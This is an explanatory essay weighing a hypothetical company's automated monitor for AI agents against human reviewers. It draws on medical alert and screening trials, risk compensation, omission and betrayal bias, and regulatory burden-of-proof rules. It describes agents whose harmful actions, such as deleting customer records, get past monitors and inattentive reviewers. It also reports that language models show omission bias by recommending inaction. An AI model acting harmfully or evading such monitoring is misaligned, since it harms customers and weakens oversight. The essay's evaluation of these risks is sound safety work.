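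The result is encouraging, but it compares quick responses with slow ones, so it doesn't show whether hospitals with the alarm do better than hospitals without it. An overstretched team may be slow to confirm an alert and also slow to provide the other care a patient needs to survive. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between the patients and still described the result only as an association. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that this means the agency found it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. This is a lower standard than showing that TREWS prevents deaths.

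Randomised trials are better evidence because chance decides who gets the alarm. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a stepped-wedge trial of 60,055 patients in 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. In this design, every ward eventually receives the alarm, but in random order. The alarm ran silently in each ward until then, so the researchers could compare similar patients with and without a visible alert. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the visible alarm (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Staff were also about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert. The alarm used a simple clinical score instead of machine learning, so a sophisticated model is evidently not essential.

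A more sophisticated alarm can also have no measurable effect. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a trial of machine-learning alerts in four children's emergency departments. When staff could see the alerts, they gave antibiotics and fluids within an hour to 39.0% of children with suspected sepsis, compared with 38.9% when they could not. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Staff said the alerts were valuable and were still using them six months later, so their approval was not a reliable sign that the alerts improved treatment.

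An alert's success seems to depend mainly on whether it reaches someone who can act on it and would not have acted anyway. In one randomised study of 598 emergency patients, also covered in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the hospital paired its sepsis warning with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours.

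Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, interviewed staff at British hospitals and similarly concluded that alerts worked better where emergency outreach teams were available around the clock and staff had few other alerts to attend to. Their figures also show that simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Mortality among patients with serious infections fell in all four hospital trusts after the alerts were introduced, but once the researchers allowed for existing trends and changes in the mix of patients, only one trust had a statistically significant fall linked to the alerts.

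An organisation that cannot randomise can compare cases just above and just below the alarm's threshold. Patients who score just above it are much like those just below, but only the first group triggers a response. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes such a study, in which an alert that brought a nurse and a doctor together cut escalations in care by 10.4 percentage points. The result applies only to patients near the threshold. The company could similarly compare agent actions that its monitor only just blocked with those it only just allowed.

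### Attention and skill in colonoscopy

A tool that works well can still make people worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI tools highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date.

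In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%. This was 2.9 percentage points higher than for unaided work in the same months, so the AI appears to help. The rate was also 3.1 points lower than for unaided work before the AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in earlier randomised trials may have come from this kind of decline in unaided detection in the comparison group. Randomising patients does not prevent the decline if the same doctors treat both groups.

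The study does not establish that AI caused the decline. After Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before, which may have affected which patients were examined and how carefully. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, and these are the adenomas that matter most. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill, and they may instead have looked less carefully. In laboratory experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping with a colonoscopy, and doctors looking for breast cancer missed more cases when they expected AI support.

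Later research found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
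| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. Their polyp detection rate remained higher afterwards, but largely because the three who had found polyps least often did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last phase. The increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. Neither group got significantly worse. The trial was large enough that a decline proportionally as large as the Polish one is unlikely, though it measured polyps instead of adenomas and did not randomise the order of the phases.

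The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) discusses a three-year, single-centre study that also found no decline in doctors' unaided work. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for some caution.

These studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a general loss of skill within a few years. Short-term inattention is more plausible, especially when people expect the tool to be on. It may explain why the Polish clinics, which kept switching between working with and without AI, had a different result from the Norwegian ones. None of the studies followed doctors who had trained with AI from the start and never learned to work without it.

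David Bates of Harvard raised a related concern at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. The greater accuracy partly offsets the weaker oversight. If the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches falls from 60% to 10%, the reviewer and tool together miss 2.25 times as many, whatever the tool's accuracy. That means 25 more misses per 100 harmful actions with a tool that catches 50%, but only 2.5 more with one that catches 95%. The tool's usual accuracy doesn't help if it breaks down or meets a kind of harm it was not designed for, because the inattentive reviewer is then the only check left.

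### Removing the older protection in breast screening

An organisation can also reduce the older protection deliberately and carefully, as a large Swedish trial did. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, AI software assigned each scan a risk score. High-risk scans still went to two radiologists, while the others went to one, who could also see the software's findings. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026).

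The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval allowed for an increase of at most 18%, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

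AI-supported screening also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and gave no more false alarms. Most of the increase in detection came from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. If AI-supported screening had found only 5.0 per 1,000, it would have detected about 76% of cancers, even with the lower rate of interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, so the higher detection rate probably overstates the benefit to patients.

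Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that a safeguard can take over part of an older protection without weakening the protection overall. The trial measured the radiologists and the software together, so its results already include the effects of any inattention by the radiologists and any cancers that both missed. The software could also add to what the radiologists find, because it recognises about half of interval cancers from the earlier scan, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. But the women joined in 2021 and 2022, so the trial cannot show how radiologists will read scans after ten years of using the software.

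Other ways of using AI in breast screening have had less consistent results. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a meta-analysis of more than a million screenings, found that AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. When the AI acted as an independent reader, the change in the number of women called back for further tests ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending partly on how the clinic settled disagreements between the AI and the radiologist. A hospital that buys the software used in Sweden but organises the work differently may not get the Swedish results.

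The company could copy the Swedish approach by having reviewers read fewer routine actions while still covering the sensitive systems. If it dismissed all its reviewers, it would miss only a modest number of additional cases, but it would also lose the people most likely to notice that the monitor was failing.

### Taking more risk

People who feel safer may also behave less safely, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of seat belts and other safety equipment that US law required in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset nearly all of the benefit by driving less carefully, and that some of the harm had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians.

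Later research does not support a complete offset. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat belt use and road deaths across US states over time. They found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, with no significant evidence that it made drivers more dangerous to others. The reduction was smaller than the US government had estimated, so the study doesn't support taking engineering estimates at face value either.

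Partial compensation reduces a safeguard's benefit without cancelling it. Under the company's current arrangement, 70 of the 100 harmful actions attempted each month go undetected. With the monitor, 20 would. If managers felt safe enough to give the agents more work, and attempts doubled to 200, the monitor would miss 40. Attempts would have to reach 350 a month before as many went undetected as do now. Anthropic reported a much smaller increase among business users of its own monitor, about 25% more code changes, and the extra work has value of its own.

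The company should worry more about which systems the agents can access. If managers let them work on the payment system because a monitor is in place, one missed case could do many times more harm than it does today. If the number of attempts stayed the same, the benefit of missing fewer cases would disappear once the average miss did 3.5 times as much harm. There is also reason to expect more risk compensation than the seat belt studies found, because drivers bear much of the risk of their own carelessness, whereas a manager who gives an agent wider access mostly puts customers at risk.

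### Measuring people and tool together

The company therefore needs to compare how many harmful actions get past the reviewers alone with how many get past the monitor and reviewers together. It has already tested the reviewers alone with 50 planted cases. It should run any larger test of them before it switches the monitor on, because the reviewers may change once they work with the monitor, as the Polish doctors may have done.

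Afterwards, it should plant the same mix of cases in normal work and count those that neither the monitor nor the reviewers catch. It can also set the monitor to let some planted cases through, since they are harmless. If the reviewers used to find 30% of such cases and now find 10%, they are relying on the monitor.

Fifty cases per test are too few for this comparison, because a fall in the combined detection rate from 80% to 70% could easily be chance. With 200 cases in each test, it probably would not be. The company should also introduce the monitor to its teams in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did with their wards, so that it does not credit the monitor with an improvement that was happening anyway.

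Planted cases cannot reveal every change, so the company should also record how many actions people read, what share of alerts they answer and which systems the agents can reach. It should repeat the tests after a year, when reviewers are used to the monitor and some have never worked without it.

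## Why harm from acting is judged more harshly than harm from not acting

The company's calculation gives harm the same weight whether the monitor causes it or fails to prevent it. Many people judge harm from acting to be worse than harm from doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment about a tennis player, John, who knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one version, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, the opponent picks the dressing before John can recommend it, and John says nothing. Of 33 participants, ten thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he said nothing.

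### The vaccination experiments

Ritov and Baron's best-known experiment, from 1990, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic in which their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child. A parent who only wanted to minimise the child's risk of death would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000, but most participants answered well below 9. Their answers averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

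Accepting at most five deaths from the vaccine to prevent ten from flu means counting each vaccine death as two flu deaths. The same weighting would reverse the company's decision. Counting the 1,400 units of monthly harm from the monitor's false alarms and outages double would raise the total harm with the monitor from 2,400 to 3,800, more than the 3,500 with the reviewers alone. The monitor loses its advantage once the harm it causes counts about 1.8 times as much as the harm it fails to prevent.

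Baron and Ritov's main explanation is that people treat doing nothing as the starting point, so they see deaths from the vaccine as a loss and the flu deaths it prevents as a gain. People also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion). In line with this, the bias fell sharply when Ritov and Baron told participants that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. But loss aversion cannot easily explain the people who would accept no risk from the vaccine, because they gave the prevented deaths no weight.

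The way vaccines work may add to the reluctance. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, explains that a vaccine's benefits show up reliably only in figures for whole populations, while its harms, real or alleged, happen to identifiable people. Successful vaccination also means that few parents have seen the disease. AI safeguards have the same problem, because customers whose records the monitor saves will never know it, while those who lose records in an outage will complain.

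### Inaction and the status quo

Doing nothing usually keeps things as they are, so researchers can easily confuse omission bias with status quo bias, a preference for the existing state of affairs. Ritov and Baron separated the two in 1992. Participants favoured giving up the status quo when keeping it required action and giving it up did not. They had no preference for the status quo when both options required action. When both options led to something new, they still preferred the one that required no action. However, later experiments, including Baron and Ritov's own in 1994, found a separate preference for the status quo, so both biases are probably real.

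The distinction matters because a developer decides what happens when a user does nothing. Omission bias favours using Anthropic's Claude Code monitor on plans where it is the default, but favours leaving it off in large businesses, which have to switch it on themselves.

People also expect to feel worse about a bad result if their own action caused it. In 1994 Baron and Ritov asked 62 Israeli students about two investors who ended up with the same amount of money, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the other choice would have paid more, 68% thought the investor who kept the shares would feel better, but when it would have paid less, more than half thought the one who switched would. A manager who expects to be judged mainly on failures therefore has a reason not to act.

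### How common the bias is

In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that the questions in earlier studies had made reluctance to vaccinate look more common than it was. They put vaccination choices to 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. In their data, people's choices depended on how much they expected to regret each bad outcome, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices, although people do not always know the reasons for their choices.

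Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new experiments in which the bias appeared again. They accepted that people differ widely and that some prefer action, and concluded that the bias depends more on whether someone causes the harm directly than on whether they act. If they are right, people will judge a monitor that blocks an action and corrupts some records more harshly than one that wrongly advises an engineer to block it, even if the damage is identical.

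Baron and Ritov also argued that the bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority of people have it. A minority can decide the outcome in an organisation where any one person can stop a release. If one in five managers has a strong omission bias and five managers must all approve the monitor, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five has the bias.

A later meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman found that the asymmetry exists on average and is stronger when people judge morality and blame than when they make decisions. Managers who would not show this bias in their own choices may still expect customers, journalists and courts to show it.

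### When a protective device does the harm

People seem especially unwilling to accept harm from something they trusted to protect them, a reaction known as betrayal aversion. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes the original study of safety devices, which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published in 2003. Participants chose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. The risk of dying in a serious accident was 2% with one airbag and 1% with the other, but the second airbag added a 0.01% risk that the force of its opening would kill someone who would otherwise have survived.

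In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 people would die with the weaker airbag and 101 with the stronger one, including one killed by the airbag itself. Anyone who prefers the weaker airbag treats one death caused by an airbag as at least as bad as 100 deaths that an airbag failed to prevent. Most participants did prefer it, and Koehler and Gershoff found the same pattern with smoke alarms and vaccines. Most people chose the safer product when the researchers replaced the risk of the product itself causing harm with an equally small ordinary risk.

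*Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) reports five further studies of what weakens betrayal aversion. More people chose the safer product when its harm came from a failure to act, when they saw positive images or a visual display of the risks, and when they were choosing for someone else. People with an intuitive style of thinking also showed less betrayal aversion. A visual display is a fair way to correct the bias because it helps people understand the numbers, whereas positive images could persuade people to choose a bad airbag as easily as a good one. The result about choosing for others suggests the company's managers may accept a monitor that their customers would reject.

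Betrayal aversion also varies with who is responsible for the device. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports an online experiment from March 2021 in which 888 US residents responded to hypothetical vaccination choices. More than a third were averse to betrayal. The risk of betrayal reduced acceptance of the vaccine by 8% to 26%, and the drop was largest when scientists or the government were the source of the betrayal. A message that otherwise persuaded people to accept the vaccine did not reduce their betrayal aversion.

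These reactions can affect which safeguard does the most good. Suppose one device halves the risk of an accident but occasionally causes one, and a weaker device cuts the risk by 40% and never causes any. If 26% of people refuse the stronger device and use nothing instead, it prevents only 37% of accidents overall. A developer would then prevent more accidents by offering the weaker device, or both.

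The evidence is less consistent when the possible betrayer is a person. In a trust game, a player can take a safe payment or risk it on a stranger, who may share the proceeds or keep most of them. Aimone and colleagues asked 56 students what chance of a fair split they would need before taking the risk, first with a stranger and then with a lottery that paid the same amounts. Of these, 25 demanded better odds from the stranger, 18 demanded them from the lottery, and 13 made no distinction. The gap between 25 and 18 could easily be due to chance. The differences between individuals do not seem to be random, however, because in a follow-up with 71 people, those who were more averse to betrayal in one version of the game also tended to be so in another.

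*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found that people in six countries were less willing to take risks when another person decided the outcome. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) found no sign of this in two experiments with 841 participants, who were more willing to bet on a stranger than on a lottery they thought equally likely to pay out. These games did not test protective devices. The evidence on those comes mainly from hypothetical choices, and real buyers may behave differently, particularly if a device's rare failures receive little publicity.

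### The case for treating action differently

It can be reasonable to treat action and inaction differently. Cass Sunstein argued that people's moral rules of thumb sometimes lead to mistakes. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) suggested in their reply, *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, that it may be sensible to avoid safety products that might cause the harm they are meant to prevent, even though their own experiments had shown that doing so can leave people less safe.

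Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot compared two rescuers, each driving to save five people from drowning. The first drives past another person in danger, who dies because the rescuer does not stop. The second can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. Either way one person dies and five live, but most people think only the first rescuer may continue. A common explanation is that a person's claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim to be rescued. On this view, a vaccine that kills a healthy child wrongs that child in a way that a death from flu does not, even if the vaccine saves more children than it kills.

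The people exposed to a new risk may also never have agreed to it. Pedestrians do not choose to share the road with driverless cars. They have had a lifetime to learn how human drivers behave, and can guard against drivers' mistakes by, for example, making eye contact before crossing.

Caution also makes sense when a system is too new for its worst failures to have appeared. A software fault can affect every copy at once, whereas human reviewers usually make mistakes separately. No amount of testing can fully replace the evidence that an older arrangement has from a long record without disaster.

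Finally, it is easier to hold people responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. If officials could excuse an injury by claiming to have prevented a larger one, they could excuse almost any injury, since nobody observes the one that was prevented. The law often makes the same distinction, for example by holding a company liable for a vaccine that injures someone but not for failing to produce one.

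### Which reasons apply to the company

The company already runs the agents that delete customers' records, so it is not the bystander that much of this case assumes. If it withholds the monitor, it continues to do harm, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm gives it little reason to withhold the monitor. A regulator is closer to a bystander because it does not run the agents. But a regulator that forbids a safeguard also acts, much like someone who stops a lifeguard from entering the water.

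The argument from consent is also weaker than it looks. Customers never agreed to reviewers who miss 70% of serious incidents, and most have probably never heard of them. If false alarms take up only staff time, the monitor reduces the monthly harm to customers from 3,500 units to 1,400 (1,000 from missed cases and 400 from outages). If all customers are equally exposed, each has good reason to agree to the monitor in advance. The objection remains strong when a safeguard moves risk onto a particular group, or onto people who gain nothing from it.

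Unknown failures are the best reason for caution, but the company should include them in its estimates instead of treating them as enough reason to withhold the monitor. It could triple its estimate of the monthly chance of an outage, from 2% to 6%, to allow for faults nobody has imagined. The estimated harm with the monitor would then be 3,200 units a month, still less than the 3,500 with the reviewers alone. After that, the company should not count the monitor's newness against it again. The agents are also new, so the current arrangement does not have a long record either.

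The company can deal with unclear responsibility without withholding the monitor. It can make a named manager answerable for what the reviewers miss, just as another manager would be answerable for the monitor's mistakes.

### Bias towards action

Some people make the opposite mistake, especially after a scandal. If regret drives these choices, as Connolly and Reb found, publicity can change which mistake people fear. A manager who might have feared being blamed for a faulty monitor may, after a well-known incident, fear being the one who did nothing.

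Suppose a leaked login token makes the news, and the company responds by making its monitor stricter. The monitor now catches 85% of harmful actions instead of 80%, but false alarms that cause harm rise from 1,000 a month to 3,000. Missed cases cause 750 units of harm, false alarms 3,000 and outages 400, for a total of 4,150. The company can say that it has tightened security, but the total harm is greater than the 3,500 units it would have with no monitor.

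Pressure to act can also lead a company to remove a safeguard that works. The company has already allowed for an occasional outage in its calculation. Before it switches the monitor off in response to one, it should ask whether the outage shows that outages are more likely than it had assumed.

People who build or sell a safeguard have their own reasons to favour deploying it. They have spent months fixing the failures they know about, and they usually choose the tests. The Claude Code monitor, for example, did much worse in tests by Yang and colleagues than in tests by Anthropic's engineers. The tests differed, so the gap does not measure the engineers' optimism, but a buyer should still ask for results on cases the seller did not choose. The seller's figures may prove fairly accurate, as Waymo's largely did when insurance researchers studied its crashes independently.

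### The reversal test

In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect status quo bias. Under this test, someone who thinks that either increasing or reducing some quantity would be bad should explain why the present level is the best one. If they cannot, they may be attached to the status quo. Bostrom and Ord developed the test for debates about human enhancement, such as whether to raise people's intelligence.

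For a safeguard, the simplest version is to ask whether we would remove it if it were already in place. Suppose the monitor is running and someone proposes going back to the reviewers alone. This would avoid 1,400 units of harm a month from false alarms and outages, but harmful actions would cause 2,500 units more. Few managers would approve this. Managers who would refuse both to remove the monitor and to introduce it probably object to the change rather than to the monitor.

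The test also applies to driverless cars. If Waymo's cars already carried the passengers and a city proposed to replace them with average human drivers, it would have to justify about 840 more injury crashes over the 271 million miles the cars have driven. Studies of public attitudes rarely make this comparison. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), they mostly examine how favourably people see the new technology, not how dissatisfied they are with the alternative.

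The simple test can mislead when switching is expensive. If installing the monitor would cost more than the 26,400 units it would save over 24 months, and removing it would also be expensive, the company could reasonably refuse to do either.

People also adapt to a safeguard, so removing it may do more harm than never having had it. If the reviewers came to rely on the monitor and their detection rate fell from 30% to 10%, removing it would leave them missing 90 harmful actions a month instead of 70. The managers' reluctance to remove the monitor would then partly reflect this dependence. Imagining that the monitor has worked for years also assumes that no disaster has happened, which a cautious manager doubts. Imagining instead that someone switched it on yesterday avoids both problems.

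Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, deals with some of these problems. Suppose a faulty update is about to raise the number of harmful actions the agents attempt from 100 a month to 350. The monitor would miss 20% of them, or 70, the same number that go undetected today, so the company might well install it to keep things as they are. Suppose the agents are then repaired and attempts fall back to 100. If the company would keep the monitor then, and not merely because removal would be expensive or its reviewers had grown careless, it has a good reason to install the monitor now.

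Once a safeguard is in place, omission bias and status quo bias both favour keeping it. Managers who would remove it anyway probably have a real objection to it, so the company learns more from an answer in favour of removal than from one against it.

### Omission bias in language models

Organisations also ask language models for advice on such choices, and the models can show the same bias. According to *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 PNAS study by Cheung and colleagues found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. The study tested only a few models, on 13 pairs of scenarios.

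Lee and colleagues built a larger test called OMIT, with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first question, the friend is waiting for the driver's instruction, and the model must say whether the driver should give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether the driver should stop the friend. Answering yes to the first question and no to the second would end the deer's suffering in both cases. A model that answers no to both has recommended inaction twice even though the outcomes are opposite, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. They count two yes answers as action bias.

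These are the results for the eight models in the main test:

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
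| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the least of any model, but it recommended action both times in more than a fifth of cases, so it was less consistent overall than Llama 3.1 70B. These models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, whose rates could be quite different.

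The percentages also overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 680 ambiguous dilemmas from five philosophical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only those in which at least two standpoints consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged about 30% omission bias on these dilemmas, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all usable dilemmas. Answering no twice is also not necessarily a mistake, because someone might do so on the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Lee and colleagues do not assume that either action or inaction is morally better.

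They also tested four instructions meant to reduce omission bias. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced it on average, as did asking it to state a moral principle and then apply it, but both also increased action bias. Omission bias got worse when they asked the model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, or to imagine the version with the opposite default before answering. The last instruction is close to asking the model to perform a reversal test.

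A company that wants a model's advice on its monitor should therefore run the test itself, in two separate conversations. In one, it can ask whether to switch the monitor on. In the other, it can say that the monitor will start tonight unless someone cancels it, and ask whether to cancel. If the model answers no both times, the company has learned only that the model prefers to leave things as they are.

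## Burden of proof in regulation and liability law

Even a company that corrects for its own biases may be unable to prove that its monitor is better than its reviewers. Rules about the burden of proof determine who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and which option goes ahead if the evidence falls short.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve a monitor for AI agents, using the company's own estimates. The company expects 3,500 units of harm a month with the reviewers alone and 2,400 with the monitor, and values each unit at $100. The table applies four common rules to the monitor, and then to the reviewers as if they also needed approval.

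| Rule | What someone must show | Monitor | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove it safe first | The company shows that the risk is below a fixed limit | Rejected | Rejected |
| At least as safe | The company shows that total harm is no greater than with the alternative | Approved on the best estimate | Rejected |
| Benefits outweigh risks | The company shows that it does more good than harm | Approved | Approved |
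| Allowed unless harmful | The regulator shows that it does unacceptable harm | Allowed | Allowed |

Regulators rarely make an existing arrangement apply, so in practice a strict rule rejects the monitor and leaves the reviewers in place.

### Four rules for one monitor

Some industries set a numerical limit on how often a dangerous failure may occur. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation standard that failures preventing a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from experience would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, so manufacturers rely largely on analysing how parts fail. Similarly, the company would need about 25 years without an outage to show from experience alone that the monthly chance of one is below 1%. A fixed limit works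 best for a mature technology whose failures engineers understand.

European transport regulators use a comparative rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". Under this rule, a new railway system, for example, must pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. The word "overall" allows trade-offs. The monitor causes outages that the reviewers never did, but it passes because it prevents more harm than it causes.

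US aviation has a similar rule with a different baseline. The Federal Aviation Administration can approve a design that breaks a specific requirement if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. The baseline is the safety the requirement would provide if people followed it, not what they achieve in practice. Under this rule, if the company's handbook were based on the assumption that reviewers catch 90% of serious incidents, the monitor would have to match that level of protection, even though the company has never had it.

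Medical regulators weigh a product's benefits against its risks, so they can approve a drug with severe side effects for a severe disease. The monitor passes this test because it prevents an extra 2,500 units of harm a month and causes 1,400. A regulator using the test should keep commercial benefits separate, or a developer could use its own profits to offset harm to other people. Ziosi and colleagues say that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify. Medical regulators also use comparisons, as the US Food and Drug Administration did when it cleared the TREWS sepsis alarm.

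Most software reaches customers without prior approval, so the regulator has to find any harm afterwards. This lets developers release useful safeguards quickly, but it also lets them release bad ones, and the evidence against the bad ones is usually in the developer's own logs.

The required level of confidence can matter as much as the rule. A regulator that required 95% confidence that the monitor was at least as safe would reject it, because the reviewers' true detection rate might be as high as 44%, and the monitor loses its advantage above about 41%. If the company planted 100 cases instead of 50 and the reviewers again found 30%, the upper limit on their detection rate would fall to about 40%, and the monitor would pass.

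A regulator choosing between a strict and a lenient rule has to compare the mistakes each would allow. Suppose it expects 100 applications, of which 60 are for safeguards that reduce harm. Under a strict rule, it would approve 20 of the good safeguards and one bad one. Under a lenient rule, it would approve 55 good ones and 20 bad ones. If each good safeguard prevents 1,100 units of harm a month, the lenient rule prevents an extra 38,500 units a month but allows 19 more bad safeguards. The lenient rule is therefore better only if each bad safeguard causes less than about 2,000 units of harm a month, or about 1.8 times what a good one prevents.

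### What AI law requires

AI law has so far mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable, but sets no numerical limit. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but lets them set the limit.

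The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk and add a safety margin, in case models improve after testing, tests miss abilities, or people get around protections. In their assessment, developers often leave out the margin. A regulator that wanted a 20% margin for the company's monitor would approve it only if total harm stayed below 2,800 units. The monitor would pass at the estimated 2,400 but fail if outages were three times as likely.

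Developers also mostly define their limits by what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon, rather than by how likely and severe the harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes protections hard to justify or calibrate, because the limits are not tied to particular ways harm could occur. They also find no settled way to combine risks, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company. AI has no equivalent, so two developers can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence without either breaking a rule.

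### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce something new. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A strong form appears in the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

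The weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle can lead to opposite decisions about a safeguard. The monitor is a precaution against harm from the agents, so under the weak form, uncertainty about its exact detection rate is no reason to delay it. A regulator that treats the monitor as the new activity could use the strong form to block it.

Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option and so gives no guidance. Deploying the monitor risks an outage, and withholding it risks the 70 harmful actions that reviewers miss each month. Sunstein argues that people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others, often those of leaving things as they are.

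Defenders reply that the principle should apply to a narrower set of cases. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that decision-makers should avoid the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, would gain relatively little by taking the risk, and could reach an unacceptable outcome only through the riskier options. Sunstein makes a similar concession in his own Anti-Catastrophe Principle. These conditions answer the objection because they require a real difference between the options. An irreversible loss justifies extra caution because nobody can learn from it and try again.

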